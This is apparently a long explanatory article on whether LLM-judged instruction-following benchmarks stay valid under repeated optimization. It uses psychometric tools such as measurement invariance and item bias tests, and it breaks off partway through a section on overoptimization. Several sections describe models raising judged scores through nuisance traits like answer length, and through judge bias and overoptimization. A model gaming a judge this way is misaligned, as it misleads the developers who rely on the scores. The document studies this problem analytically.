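# Does an LLM-judged benchmark measure the same thing after repeated optimization?

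## LLM-judged benchmarks and what a rising score can mean

In an LLM-judged benchmark, one large language model (LLM), the judge, scores other language models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Such benchmarks exist because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Travel essays, for example, can't be graded against an answer key, and paying people to compare thousands of them takes time and money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using a strong model in place of the human raters.

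Developers publish scores from LLM-judged benchmarks and also use them to decide what to train next. A developer who repeatedly changes a model's training in response to its score is optimizing the score. After enough rounds, the score may rise for reasons that have little to do with how well the model follows instructions, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Judging whether that has happened requires some knowledge of how the score is produced.

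### From one answer to a win rate

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions by Zheng and colleagues, includes a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The second turn reads: "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A."

In pairwise judging, the model under test writes its answer, and a script puts that answer next to one that a baseline model wrote to the same prompt. The judge receives the prompt and both answers and picks the better one. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so benchmarks either randomize the order or ask twice with the answers swapped. AlpacaEval 2.0, for years the best-known benchmark of this kind, has the judge reply with a single token that names one of the two answers. The script then reads off the probability that the judge gave to the tested model's answer, say 0.7 for the Hawaii post. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues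 (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate as the average of these probabilities over all the prompts:

win rate(m, b) = 100 × mean over prompts x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

Here z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability that z_m is better. A model compared with itself scores 50, and swapping the model and baseline turns a score of 40 into 60.

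Arena-Hard uses coarser verdicts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, drew its 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-step scale, from a clear win for one to a clear win for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. It gives every system a strength and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference in their strengths.

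The alternative is to ask for a number. On MT-Bench the judge usually sees one answer at a time and grades it from 1 to 10. Numbers can also feed a win rate. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a tool that runs all three benchmarks with interchangeable judges, ask the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10 and convert the scores s_A and s_B into a probability that B is better:

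P(B better than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (s_B − s_A)))

A score of 8 against a 6 gives about 0.65, so a model that beat the baseline by two points on every prompt would get a win rate of about 65%, rather than the 100% it would get from a plain count of wins. The original settings, which Lushtaku and colleagues collected, also differ in other ways.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Judge's output |
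|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | none in single-answer grading | GPT-4 | grade, 1–10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | five-level verdict |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | five-level verdict |

A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline and the judge. The *AlpacaEval* documentation lists GPT-4 with a win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, the older OpenAI model that was the first baseline. Dubois and colleagues list an entry of the same name at 23.6% in version 2.0, which uses a newer baseline and a newer judge.

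These three benchmarks are now used mostly in research on training methods. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates with and without a correction for answer length. Developers of new models more often report *MultiChallenge* (2025), which narrows the judge's task. For each test conversation, a human writes one yes-or-no question about the final answer, and the judge answers only that question. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* model card and the *Solar Open2 250B* card both include MultiChallenge, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) pairs it with Arena-Hard v2. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) added three more judged tests: AgentIF for instructions to software agents, InverseIFEval for counter-intuitive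 instructions, and SysBench for standing instructions from the system prompt. All four reports also include scores on IFBench, where a program checks the answers instead of a judge.

### How developers optimize a judged score

One method is preference training on judged pairs. The developer samples two answers to each training prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answer more probable and the other less probable. The next round repeats this process with new answers from the updated model and new judgments.

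Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training runs for up to 1,200 steps. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge scores each from 0 to 9. The algorithm turns each score into a weight by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight posts about Hawaii average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, a post that scores 8 gets a weight of +2 and a post that scores 5 gets −1. Training then makes the first post more likely and the second less likely. Because each post is compared only with others in its group, training reinforces whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring posts, even when all eight are good.

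Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's weights. The system writes n answers, ranks them with a scoring model, and submits only the top one to the benchmark. AlpacaEval's leaderboard has included an entry with "best-of-16" in its name. Using the benchmark itself to choose a model is even less visible. A training run produces dozens of checkpoints, and a team may try many recipes and keep the one with the highest score. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post in which the group behind Chatbot Arena introduced Arena-Hard, describes this as the normal use of benchmarks, which developers generally want more for selecting models than for certifying how good a model is. Prompts can be selected this way too. NVIDIA chose the system prompt for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's conversational mode using an internal brevity benchmark, half of whose score is a judge's rating of answer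 quality, and it reports the model's score on that same benchmark.

In practice the routes combine. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes several iterations of reinforcement learning for chat, in which a judge built from the Ultra model itself provided the reward. After each iteration the team ran internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them.

What a rising score means depends on how closely the training signal resembles the benchmark. If the same judge supplies the reward and the final score, any quirk of that judge inflates both. A related judge, from the same family or trained on the benchmark judge's verdicts, may share only some of its quirks. Liu and colleagues deliberately set up this second case by training small judges on labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then using the larger model to evaluate the finished systems. Training can also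 share only its prompts with the benchmark and take its reward from a program or from people. NVIDIA lists SysBench and InverseIFEval among the sources of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's training data and also reports scores on both, but the shared names don't establish whether the training items are the test prompts. A separate concern is that the judge may be related to the model under test. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), whose model descends from the Qwen family, points out that its main judge, DeepSeek-V3, does not.

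### Construct, reliability and validity

In psychometrics, the science of testing people, a construct is the quality that a test's makers want to measure. A test is reliable to the extent that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

Reliability is easier to check than validity. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same model on Arena-Hard three times and got 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. Such agreement does not establish validity, as an example in AlpacaEval's documentation shows. One of the judges its developers compared, called "longest", always picks the longer answer, so its verdicts never vary. It matches the majority of human raters on 62.2% of pairs, close to the 65.7% for a single human rater. Yet when "longest" ranks whole systems, its ranking correlates at only 0.27 with the human one, against 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge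 that AlpacaEval first used. The comparison covers only nine systems, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the reason for the gap is clear. "Longest" measures only length, which overlaps with human preference enough to match raters on many individual pairs, but not enough to rank systems as they do.

### What counts as following an instruction

Researchers dispute what instruction following is. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as producing a response that satisfies the user's constraints. A short program can check format constraints, such as a word count or starting each sentence with the letter A. Semantic constraints, such as a tone or an intended audience, need a judge. FollowBench, one of the tests in *SEIF* (2026), sorts constraints into content, situation, style, format and example. On all these accounts, an answer succeeds when it does what the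 user asked.

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge decides which answer is better overall, so its verdict reflects accuracy, depth and skill at the task. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Arena-Hard leans towards coding and mathematics while AlpacaEval's prompts are more open-ended, so a model could raise its Arena-Hard score by becoming better at programming. In *HELM Instruct* (2024), Stanford CRFM objected to reducing evaluation to a single preference and proposed absolute ratings on several dimensions.

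The broad and narrow readings differ most over more detailed answers. When LMSYS gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt asking for as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 23.2 to 29.86 with no change to the model. A system prompt asking it to be chatty also lengthened the answers, but the score barely moved, to 23.89. LMSYS allowed that more detailed answers may simply be more helpful. That would be a real gain on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one, because a model that adds detail to a blog post when the user didn't ask for it is following the instruction no better than before. If the prompt asks for brevity, extra detail is a failure, and NVIDIA's brevity benchmark treats conciseness as an instruction to obey. The two readings can also give opposite results for the same training run. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a gain of 5.5 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and a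 loss of 1.7 on IFEval, a program-checked test of format constraints, and interprets this as a trade-off between answer quality and strict compliance. Judging whether a score has kept its meaning therefore requires first deciding which of these meanings it had.

### Four explanations of a rise from 40% to 60%

Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons before training and 60% after five rounds. It may now follow instructions better. For example, it might keep to the letter-A rule that it used to break after two sentences. A human rater or a program that played no part in the training would then detect the improvement too.

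The model may instead have acquired a nuisance trait, a feature that affects the score but isn't part of the construct. Length is the usual example. Dubois and colleagues note that such a feature can predict human preferences at first but become less predictive once model builders start to optimize the metric. Length is a fair sign of care when only models that produce careful answers write long ones, but it stops being one when every developer trains for length.

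Contamination would also raise the score. The prompts of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are public and do not change. They can enter training data as exact copies, as paraphrases in machine-written exercises, or along with verdicts from the benchmark's judge. A contaminated model does better on these prompts than on new ones of equal difficulty.

A score can also rise because the judge has changed, even if the model has not changed in any way that matters. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that companies silently update the closed models they host, including GPT-4o, and eventually retire them. NVIDIA was still using GPT-4o to judge MultiChallenge in November 2026. The effect of a new judge can be as large as the whole rise in this example. On Arena-Hard, LMSYS found that Yi-34B-Chat scored 23.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 46.6 with Claude 3 Opus. When Xu and colleagues had three recent judges score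 identical answers, the scores shifted by 5 to 9 points, though the order of the models hardly changed. Scores also depend on the benchmark's settings. Arena-Hard v2.0 has two official judges and an optional adjustment for style, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results from GPT-4.1 without that adjustment.

Several of these can be true at once. A single round of reinforcement learning can teach a model both to follow the letter-A rule and to write three more paragraphs, and the judge may reward both. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that over four successive checkpoints, the model's MultiChallenge score rose from 53.3 to 60.3, 62.8 and 63.8, while its score on IFBench, which has no judge, rose from 62.3 to 78.4, 80.0 and 81.7. The rise on IFBench makes it hard to attribute the whole MultiChallenge gain to the judge's preferences. But the instruction-following training used rewards from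 both program checks and judges, so neither benchmark was fully independent of the optimization, and the total scores can't show how much of the 10.5-point gain on MultiChallenge came from each cause. Separating the causes requires comparing models from different rounds that are equally good at following instructions. If the score has kept its meaning, these models should have the same chance of each result, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance.

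## Measurement invariance and item bias applied to training rounds

Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to the testing of language models:

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the score, θ (theta) is the test-taker's level of the construct, and g is the group. The equation means that if you know θ, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the likely score. For a benchmark, θ is how well a model follows instructions and g is the training round that produced it. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) cites a definition by Mellenbergh that covers occasions of measurement as well as groups. Training rounds resemble both, since each round produces a different model and the rounds happen in sequence.

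Invariance doesn't require equal averages. Round 5 may win far more comparisons than round 1 simply because its models have a higher θ.

### The four levels

Researchers rarely test the full definition directly. They fit a statistical model to the item scores in each group and then compare its parameters. In the simplest version, the score on item i is

X_i = ν_i + λ_i θ + ε_i

Suppose X_i is the judge's grade, from 1 to 10, on one MT-Bench prompt. The loading λ_i is how many points the grade rises when θ rises by one unit. The intercept ν_i is the expected grade when θ is zero, and the residual ε_i covers everything else that moves the grade. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

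| Level | What must be equal in every round | What a developer may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | the number of traits, and which prompts reflect which trait | the general structure only, not scores |
| Metric | also the loadings λ | correlations and slopes, and whether models keep their rank order |
| Scalar | also the intercepts ν | the average θ of different rounds |
| Strict | also the variance of the residuals ε | the scores of single checkpoints |

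*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, states that researchers cannot compare scale scores across groups if configural invariance fails. With metric invariance, a one-unit rise in the construct means the same thing in every group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which examines a European values survey, concludes that researchers may then compare covariances and regression slopes. *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept*, a study of school pupils, states that metric invariance over time also lets researchers examine whether individuals keep their rank order.

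To claim that the average model improved between rounds, a developer needs scalar invariance, not just metric invariance. If a prompt has a loading of 0.8 in both rounds but its intercept rises from 3 in round 1 to 4 in round 5, a model with a θ of 5 gets a grade of 7 in round 1 and 8 in round 5. The rise comes entirely from the intercept, and the model follows instructions no better. Within either round, one more unit of θ still adds 0.8 to the grade, so the developer can safely study how the grade relates to some other measure.

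Choosing a single checkpoint requires strict invariance. If grades are noisier in round 5 than in round 1, more of the mediocre round-5 checkpoints will score above a high threshold by chance, even when the rounds' average grades are comparable.

Van De Schoot and colleagues report that exact equality rarely holds in surveys of people. They describe "approximate" invariance as an alternative, in which the analyst expects differences between groups to be close to zero rather than exactly zero. A small violation on a benchmark would therefore be unremarkable, and the size of a violation matters more than whether there is one.

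### Differential item functioning

An average over 500 prompts can hide unusual results on a few of them. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a single item, where equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of success.

Win rates on a prompt can differ between rounds without DIF. Suppose each of two rounds has 100 checkpoints. In round 1, 80 are weak at following instructions and 20 are strong; in round 3, the proportions are reversed. On the Hawaii prompt, weak checkpoints beat the baseline 30% of the time and strong ones 60% of the time, whichever round they come from. Round 1 therefore wins 36 of its 100 comparisons and round 3 wins 54, a gap that comes entirely from a real difference in ability. The prompt shows no DIF because checkpoints of equal ability have the same chance of winning in either round.

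Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models each answer separately, expresses the same idea in an equation. In the version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, use, the probability P of success follows

logit P = aθ + d + γg

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P). The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and d measures how easy the item is. The group variable, g, is 0 for the reference group (here the earlier round) and 1 for the focal group (here the later round). The DIF is γ. If γ is 0.81, a later model has e^0.81, or about 2.25, times the odds of success of an equally able earlier model.

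This is uniform DIF, in which the same group has the advantage at every level of ability. *State of the psychometric methods*, a guide to health questionnaires, explains that in non-uniform DIF the discrimination differs between groups. Suppose that by round 3 every model has learned to open with a tidy summary, and the judge rewards this only when the rest of the answer is poor. Weak models would gain a lot and strong models almost nothing, so the prompt would separate weak from strong models less well than in round 1.

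### Testing a single prompt

One common test uses logistic regression. The analyst fits three models of the chance of winning on a prompt, where S is a matching score such as the win rate on the whole benchmark:

1. logit P = β₀ + β₁S
2. logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂g
3. logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂g + β₃Sg

If the round adds nothing beyond ability, model 1 fits as well as model 3. A non-zero β₂ with no interaction indicates uniform DIF, and a non-zero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36*, an analysis of a health questionnaire, follows a criterion that Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990, flagging an item when model 3 fits significantly better than model 1 at the 5% level. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the corrected threshold would be 0.01%. *Differential item functioning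 (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends at least 200 respondents per group and advises analysts to consider effect size as well as significance.

The Mantel–Haenszel test is older and needs no model of how success depends on ability. The analyst sorts test-takers into ability levels, counts successes and failures for each group within each level, and pools the results into one odds ratio:

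OR = Σ(R₁F₀ / N) ÷ Σ(F₁R₀ / N)

R₁ and R₀ are the reference group's wins and losses at one level, F₁ and F₀ are the focal group's, N is the number of test-takers at that level, and the sums run over the levels. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, who study American school tests, use ten levels. The usual report converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(OR)

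Suppose a developer matches 50 answers to the Hawaii prompt from round 1 with 50 from round 3. All of them come from checkpoints with about the same win rate on the other prompts, so one ability level is enough. Round 1 wins 20 of its 50 comparisons and round 3 wins 30. With round 1 as the reference group,

OR = (20 × 20 / 100) ÷ (30 × 30 / 100) = 4 / 9 = 0.444

Δ = −2.35 × ln(0.444) = +1.91

The positive sign means that the prompt favours round 3. The Educational Testing Service, the American company that runs the GRE graduate admission test, classes DIF as large when the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The example's delta of 1.91 is above 1.5, but with 50 answers per round its standard error is about 0.96, so it is not significantly greater than 1. It is just significantly different from zero, which puts it in the intermediate class. With the same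 proportions, the developer would need roughly 150 answers per round to call the DIF large at the usual one-sided 5% level.

The method is also better suited to uniform than to non-uniform DIF, because an advantage for weak models and a disadvantage for strong ones can cancel in the pooled ratio. It can work with small samples, but mainly when the groups have the same average ability, according to *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a paper on a Saudi postgraduate admission test. Training is meant to change average ability, so models from different rounds are unlikely to meet that condition.

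A flagged item isn't necessarily unfair either. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics items. Many of the words they identified as driving the predictions belonged to minor topics that the test was designed to cover. A group can be better at fractions than its overall mathematics score suggests, and a mathematics test ought to include fractions. Likewise, if the model was trained on code in round 3, Arena-Hard's coding prompts would show DIF in that round's favour, which would count as bias only if programming skill isn't part of the construct.

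### Anchor items and purification

Both tests match models on a score computed from the same prompts that are being tested for bias. If round 3 has an unfair advantage on 100 of the 500 prompts, its models' total scores are too high, and the developer will match them with round-1 models that are actually better. Round 3 will then seem to be at an unfair disadvantage on the other 400 prompts. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* points out that matching on the total score works well only if no item has DIF or if the DIF in one direction balances the DIF in the other, and it calls both assumptions unlikely.

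Anchor items, which the analyst believes work the same way in every group, would solve the problem, because matching on them alone puts the groups on one scale. An analyst without anchor items can try to find some by purification, which means testing every item, removing the flagged ones from the matching score and testing again. In the SF-36 study, the researchers stopped when two consecutive analyses flagged the same items. They kept the item under test in its own matching score, which reduces bias.

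Purification starts from a score that includes the biased items, so it can go wrong when many items have DIF. Chen and colleagues warn of masking, where biased items hide one another, and swamping, where biased items make fair ones look biased. They also object to the usual p-values, because choosing the anchors and testing the items on the same data understates the uncertainty.

### How a second trait produces DIF

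So far γ has been a number with no explanation. A nuisance trait can supply one. Let η (eta) be a model's tendency to write at length, and suppose the chance of winning on prompt j follows

logit P_j = a_jθ + c_jη + b_j

The coefficient c_j measures how strongly the judge rewards length on prompt j, and b_j is the prompt's easiness. The coefficient might be large for a request to explain photosynthesis and negative for a request for a one-line answer.

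Now suppose training raises η by an amount δ in every model and leaves θ alone. The log odds of two equally able models, one from before and one from after, differ by

[a_jθ + c_j(η + δ) + b_j] − [a_jθ + c_jη + b_j] = c_jδ

This difference is the DIF, so γ_j = c_jδ. Every prompt on which length matters now violates invariance.

But the developer can't observe θ and has to estimate it from the same verdicts. Chen and colleagues prove that adding a constant k to the later group's average ability and subtracting a_j·k from the DIF of every item j gives a model that predicts exactly the same data. When the prompts all have the same a, this adjustment can hide any DIF they share, so the developer can detect only the differences in c between prompts.

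Suppose that a = 1 and δ = 1, and that c is 1.2 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half. The judge's preference for length then raises the later models' scores on every prompt. A developer who assumes that the DIF averages zero will credit these models with a gain of 0.8 in instruction following. The first half of the prompts will show DIF of +0.4 and the second half −0.4, so the second half will wrongly appear to have become unfair to the later models.

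If c is 0.81 on every prompt, a model that won 40% of the time on each prompt now wins 60%, even though its ability to follow instructions hasn't changed. No DIF remains, so every item passes every test.

Equal c is enough only when all the prompts have the same a. The general condition is that the ratio of c to a is the same everywhere. Writing r for that ratio, so that c_j = ra_j, gives

logit P_j = a_j(θ + rη) + b_j

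The verdicts depend only on the sum θ + rη, so collecting more verdicts on these prompts cannot separate the two traits. Because the sum behaves like a single ability, the benchmark passes every internal check of whether it measures one thing.

The developer then needs an outside criterion that η does not affect. One example is a program that checks whether each sentence starts with A, without scoring the post's length. If win rates rise while the program's pass rate stays flat, length or something like it becomes a plausible explanation. Human ratings help only to the extent that the raters don't share the judge's preferences. An anchor prompt with c = 0 would also work, but the developer can't identify one from the verdicts alone.

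Some methods find the anchors automatically by assuming that most items are fair. Chen and colleagues' method selects, from all the equivalent solutions, the one with the smallest total DIF. In their example of ten items, eight fair and two with a DIF of 1, the method correctly identifies the two. Assuming that most items are fair makes sense for school tests, whose writers have already removed most of the flaws. In Maeda and Lu's data, only about 6% of items showed intermediate or larger DIF between boys and girls.

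A judge's preference for length is likely to affect most prompts. If the proportions in the ten-item example were reversed, with a DIF of 1 on eight items and none on two, shifting everything by 1 would give the smallest total DIF. The method would then classify the eight biased prompts as fair, flag the two fair ones as biased, and add the whole bias to the later models' ability estimates.

### Change over several rounds

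Testing agencies that reuse questions for years watch for item parameter drift, a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination relative to the rest of the test. A leaked question, for example, becomes easier. A benchmark developer would re-estimate the difficulty of each prompt at every round, use anchor items to put the rounds on one scale, and look for prompts whose difficulty shifts relative to the others. This check matters most when a method assumes there is no drift. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a way to pick the most informative questions for each model, and treats the questions' difficulty and discrimination as fixed when estimating the model's ability. If training has changed them, the ability estimate will be wrong.

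Clinical and organisational researchers also distinguish three kinds of change. Alpha change is a real change in the construct, measured on a scale that stays the same. In beta change, the scale shifts, so the same condition gets a different number. In gamma change, the construct takes on a new meaning. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces beta and gamma change to work by Golembiewski in 1976. It also describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, but called the programme beneficial in interviews. Howard's team suspected that the programme had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic, and proposed asking people afterwards to rate how they had been before, so that both ratings would use the same standard.

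*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 after it. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6. Two points of the three-point improvement he reported came from a change in how he used the scale.

The patient is both the person measured and the rater, whereas in an LLM-judged benchmark the judge does the rating. A developer can therefore copy Howard's remedy by having the current judge score the stored answers from round 1 alongside the new ones. This can show that the judge has changed, but if the judge has stayed the same, it can't show whether the model has learned that judge's preferences.

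The two-trait model shows how beta and gamma change can occur even with a fixed judge. Beta change occurs if every later model writes 200 more words than before. Each gets a similar bonus, so the ranking within the round still reflects θ and only the scale has moved. Gamma change occurs if the later models differ widely in length and length now decides which of them wins. The score then ranks them on something other than θ, and comparing averages between rounds no longer has a clear meaning.

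Failures of this kind have invalidated comparisons of people's scores. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe research on soldiers' symptoms of post-traumatic stress before and after service in Afghanistan or Iraq. The symptom thresholds had shifted so much that the researchers recommended treating the scores before and after service as measures of separate constructs. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a 2016 finding that the structure of several widely used depression scales also changed between assessments. A lower total score on such a scale doesn't by itself show that patients have recovered.

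Before attributing a change in scores to training, a developer has to know how much the scores move when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures how often fine-tuned models give aligned answers. When models were fine-tuned twice on the same data with different random seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error. The classifier that scored the answers accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. On a model whose answers varied little, 30 test items were enough to detect a drift of about 3 percentage points, but on more variable models, detecting a drift of 5 points would have required between 50 and 140 items. Small changes are also hard to detect on benchmarks with few prompts, such as MT-Bench.

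### Where the analogy with human testing breaks down

In a school test, each group is a sample of many different children, but a training round often produces a single checkpoint. Sampling 50 answers from that checkpoint is like giving one pupil the test 50 times, because the answers vary through randomness in the sampling while θ stays the same. Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. They ran into this difficulty when they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and had to drop 18 of its 60 questions because the answers never varied. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that factor analysis, the usual tool for checking what a test measures, depends on meaningful differences between individuals.

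Collecting many models doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Successive rounds of the same training run are even more closely related.

The dependence can make a significant result nonsignificant. Suppose the 50 answers from each of rounds 1 and 3 in the Mantel–Haenszel example came from five training runs with ten checkpoints each, and outcomes within a run had a correlation of 0.5. Each round would then carry about as much information as nine independent answers. The standard error of delta would rise from 0.96 to about 2.25, so a delta of 1.91 would be less than one standard error from zero. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models differences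 between families, but warns that the families are a working grouping and not a random sample from a wider population.

Benchmarks also have far more items and far fewer test-takers than the exams for which psychometricians built their software, and the models' abilities tend to cluster. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations based on six benchmarks to test how reliable the estimates are under these conditions.

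The largest difference is the judge. A multiple-choice exam has a fixed answer key, whereas the instrument here consists of the prompts, the baseline's answers, the judge and the judge's instructions. Psychometricians have methods for tests with human raters, including one in Van De Schoot and colleagues' collection, but raters don't normally spend thousands of hours coaching the candidates they grade. When the judge or a closely related model also supplies the training reward, the instrument helps shape the model it measures.

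*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats prompt formats as groups in a DIF analysis. It warns that a new format can change a task's difficulty and the model's capability at the same time, which group membership doesn't do in the classical theory.

Researchers who test models have a great advantage over psychologists because they can intervene, as Sühr and colleagues also stress. A researcher can shorten a model's answer and have the judge score it again to see how much length affected the score, whereas a psychologist cannot make a job applicant 20% more talkative and leave everything else about them unchanged.

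### Can developers assume invariance between fine-tuned models?

In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue mainly that AI systems should be given tests built for AI rather than tests made for people. They also argue that invariance can't be assumed when comparing models, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, as an example. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model that trains on law can raise its average a great deal. They argue that it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence has risen. They infer that nobody can claim MMLU is invariant between models fine-tuned by different amounts on different data. Since developers now mix material of this kind into the earliest stages of training, they conclude that invariance between any two language models needs evidence.

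The conclusion applies to training rounds because they are different amounts of fine-tuning. The example shows that an average can reward a narrow skill, as in the fractions problem, but it doesn't show that the law questions work differently for equally able models. The paper's worked test of invariance compares GPT-4 with people, not with another model. In that test, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to a question about being inventive, and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The argument is therefore a reason to require evidence from anyone who claims invariance, but it doesn't establish how often invariance fails between rounds.

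Sühr and colleagues discuss Hardt's defence of benchmarks, that their value lies in ranking models. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks in 2019, accuracy changed but the models kept the same order. A stable ranking might be enough for a developer who only wants to know which checkpoint is better. Sühr and colleagues accept the value of rankings but argue that they are stable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that training rounds don't meet when each one adds new data.

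*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a way to estimate ability without first defining a population of models. Item response theory needs many test-takers because it estimates an item's difficulty from which test-takers get it right. A language model can now rate an item's difficulty against a written rubric, and a single AI system can answer thousands of items. A developer could then estimate a checkpoint's ability from the difficulty at which it starts to fail. This would help with the shortage of independent models, provided the ratings are accurate, but it doesn't solve the problem of the second trait. If a round-5 model beats the baseline on prompts that the rubric rates as too hard for it, the reason could still be a higher θ or a higher η, and distinguishing them requires a measure from outside the benchmark.

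## Why optimizing a score can change its meaning: theory and evidence from human tests

The two-trait model assumed that training raises a nuisance trait such as length. Selection would have this effect, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers also keeps whatever besides quality raised their scores. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't specify whether quality stops improving or gets worse, or how soon, because that depends on how the judge's errors behave.

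### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 posts about Hawaii and a judge scores each one. Let

score = quality + judge error

Quality is how well the post follows the instructions. Judge error is everything else that makes one post score higher than another, including random noise and a consistent bias toward long posts. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, then their sum, the score, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning post scores about 2.50 more than a typical one.

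Only part of that is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share for this case:

real share of the gain = V_Q / (V_Q + V_E)

V_Q is the variance of quality among the answers, and V_E is the variance of the judge's error. When both are 1, half of the gain in score is a real gain in quality, and the winner's quality is 1.25 above that of a typical answer.

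Now suppose that several rounds of training have taught the model to follow the letter-A rule nearly every time. Its posts are better on average but differ less in quality, so V_Q has fallen to 0.25, while the judge's errors vary as much as before. The best of 16 now scores 1.97 above the average. Only a fifth of that, 0.39, is a real gain in quality. The developer sees the benefit of selection shrink by about a fifth, but the real benefit has shrunk by more than two thirds. This happened because training removed much of the variation in quality that the judge could detect, even though the judge itself did not change.

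Scoring the winner again would expose random errors but not consistent ones. If the errors are random noise, the first winner's second score averages 1.25, because the new noise is independent of the old. If they are consistent biases, the same judge gives it 2.50 again. A different judge, with errors of the same size that correlate at 0.5 with the first judge's, would give it about 1.87, which still includes half of the spurious gain.

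The example's assumptions favor the developer. Quality always rises with the score, though more slowly, because the errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare. The example also selects only from answers the model already writes. Training can push the model towards answers it would never have written before, and the judge may be less reliable on those.

### How quality rises and then falls

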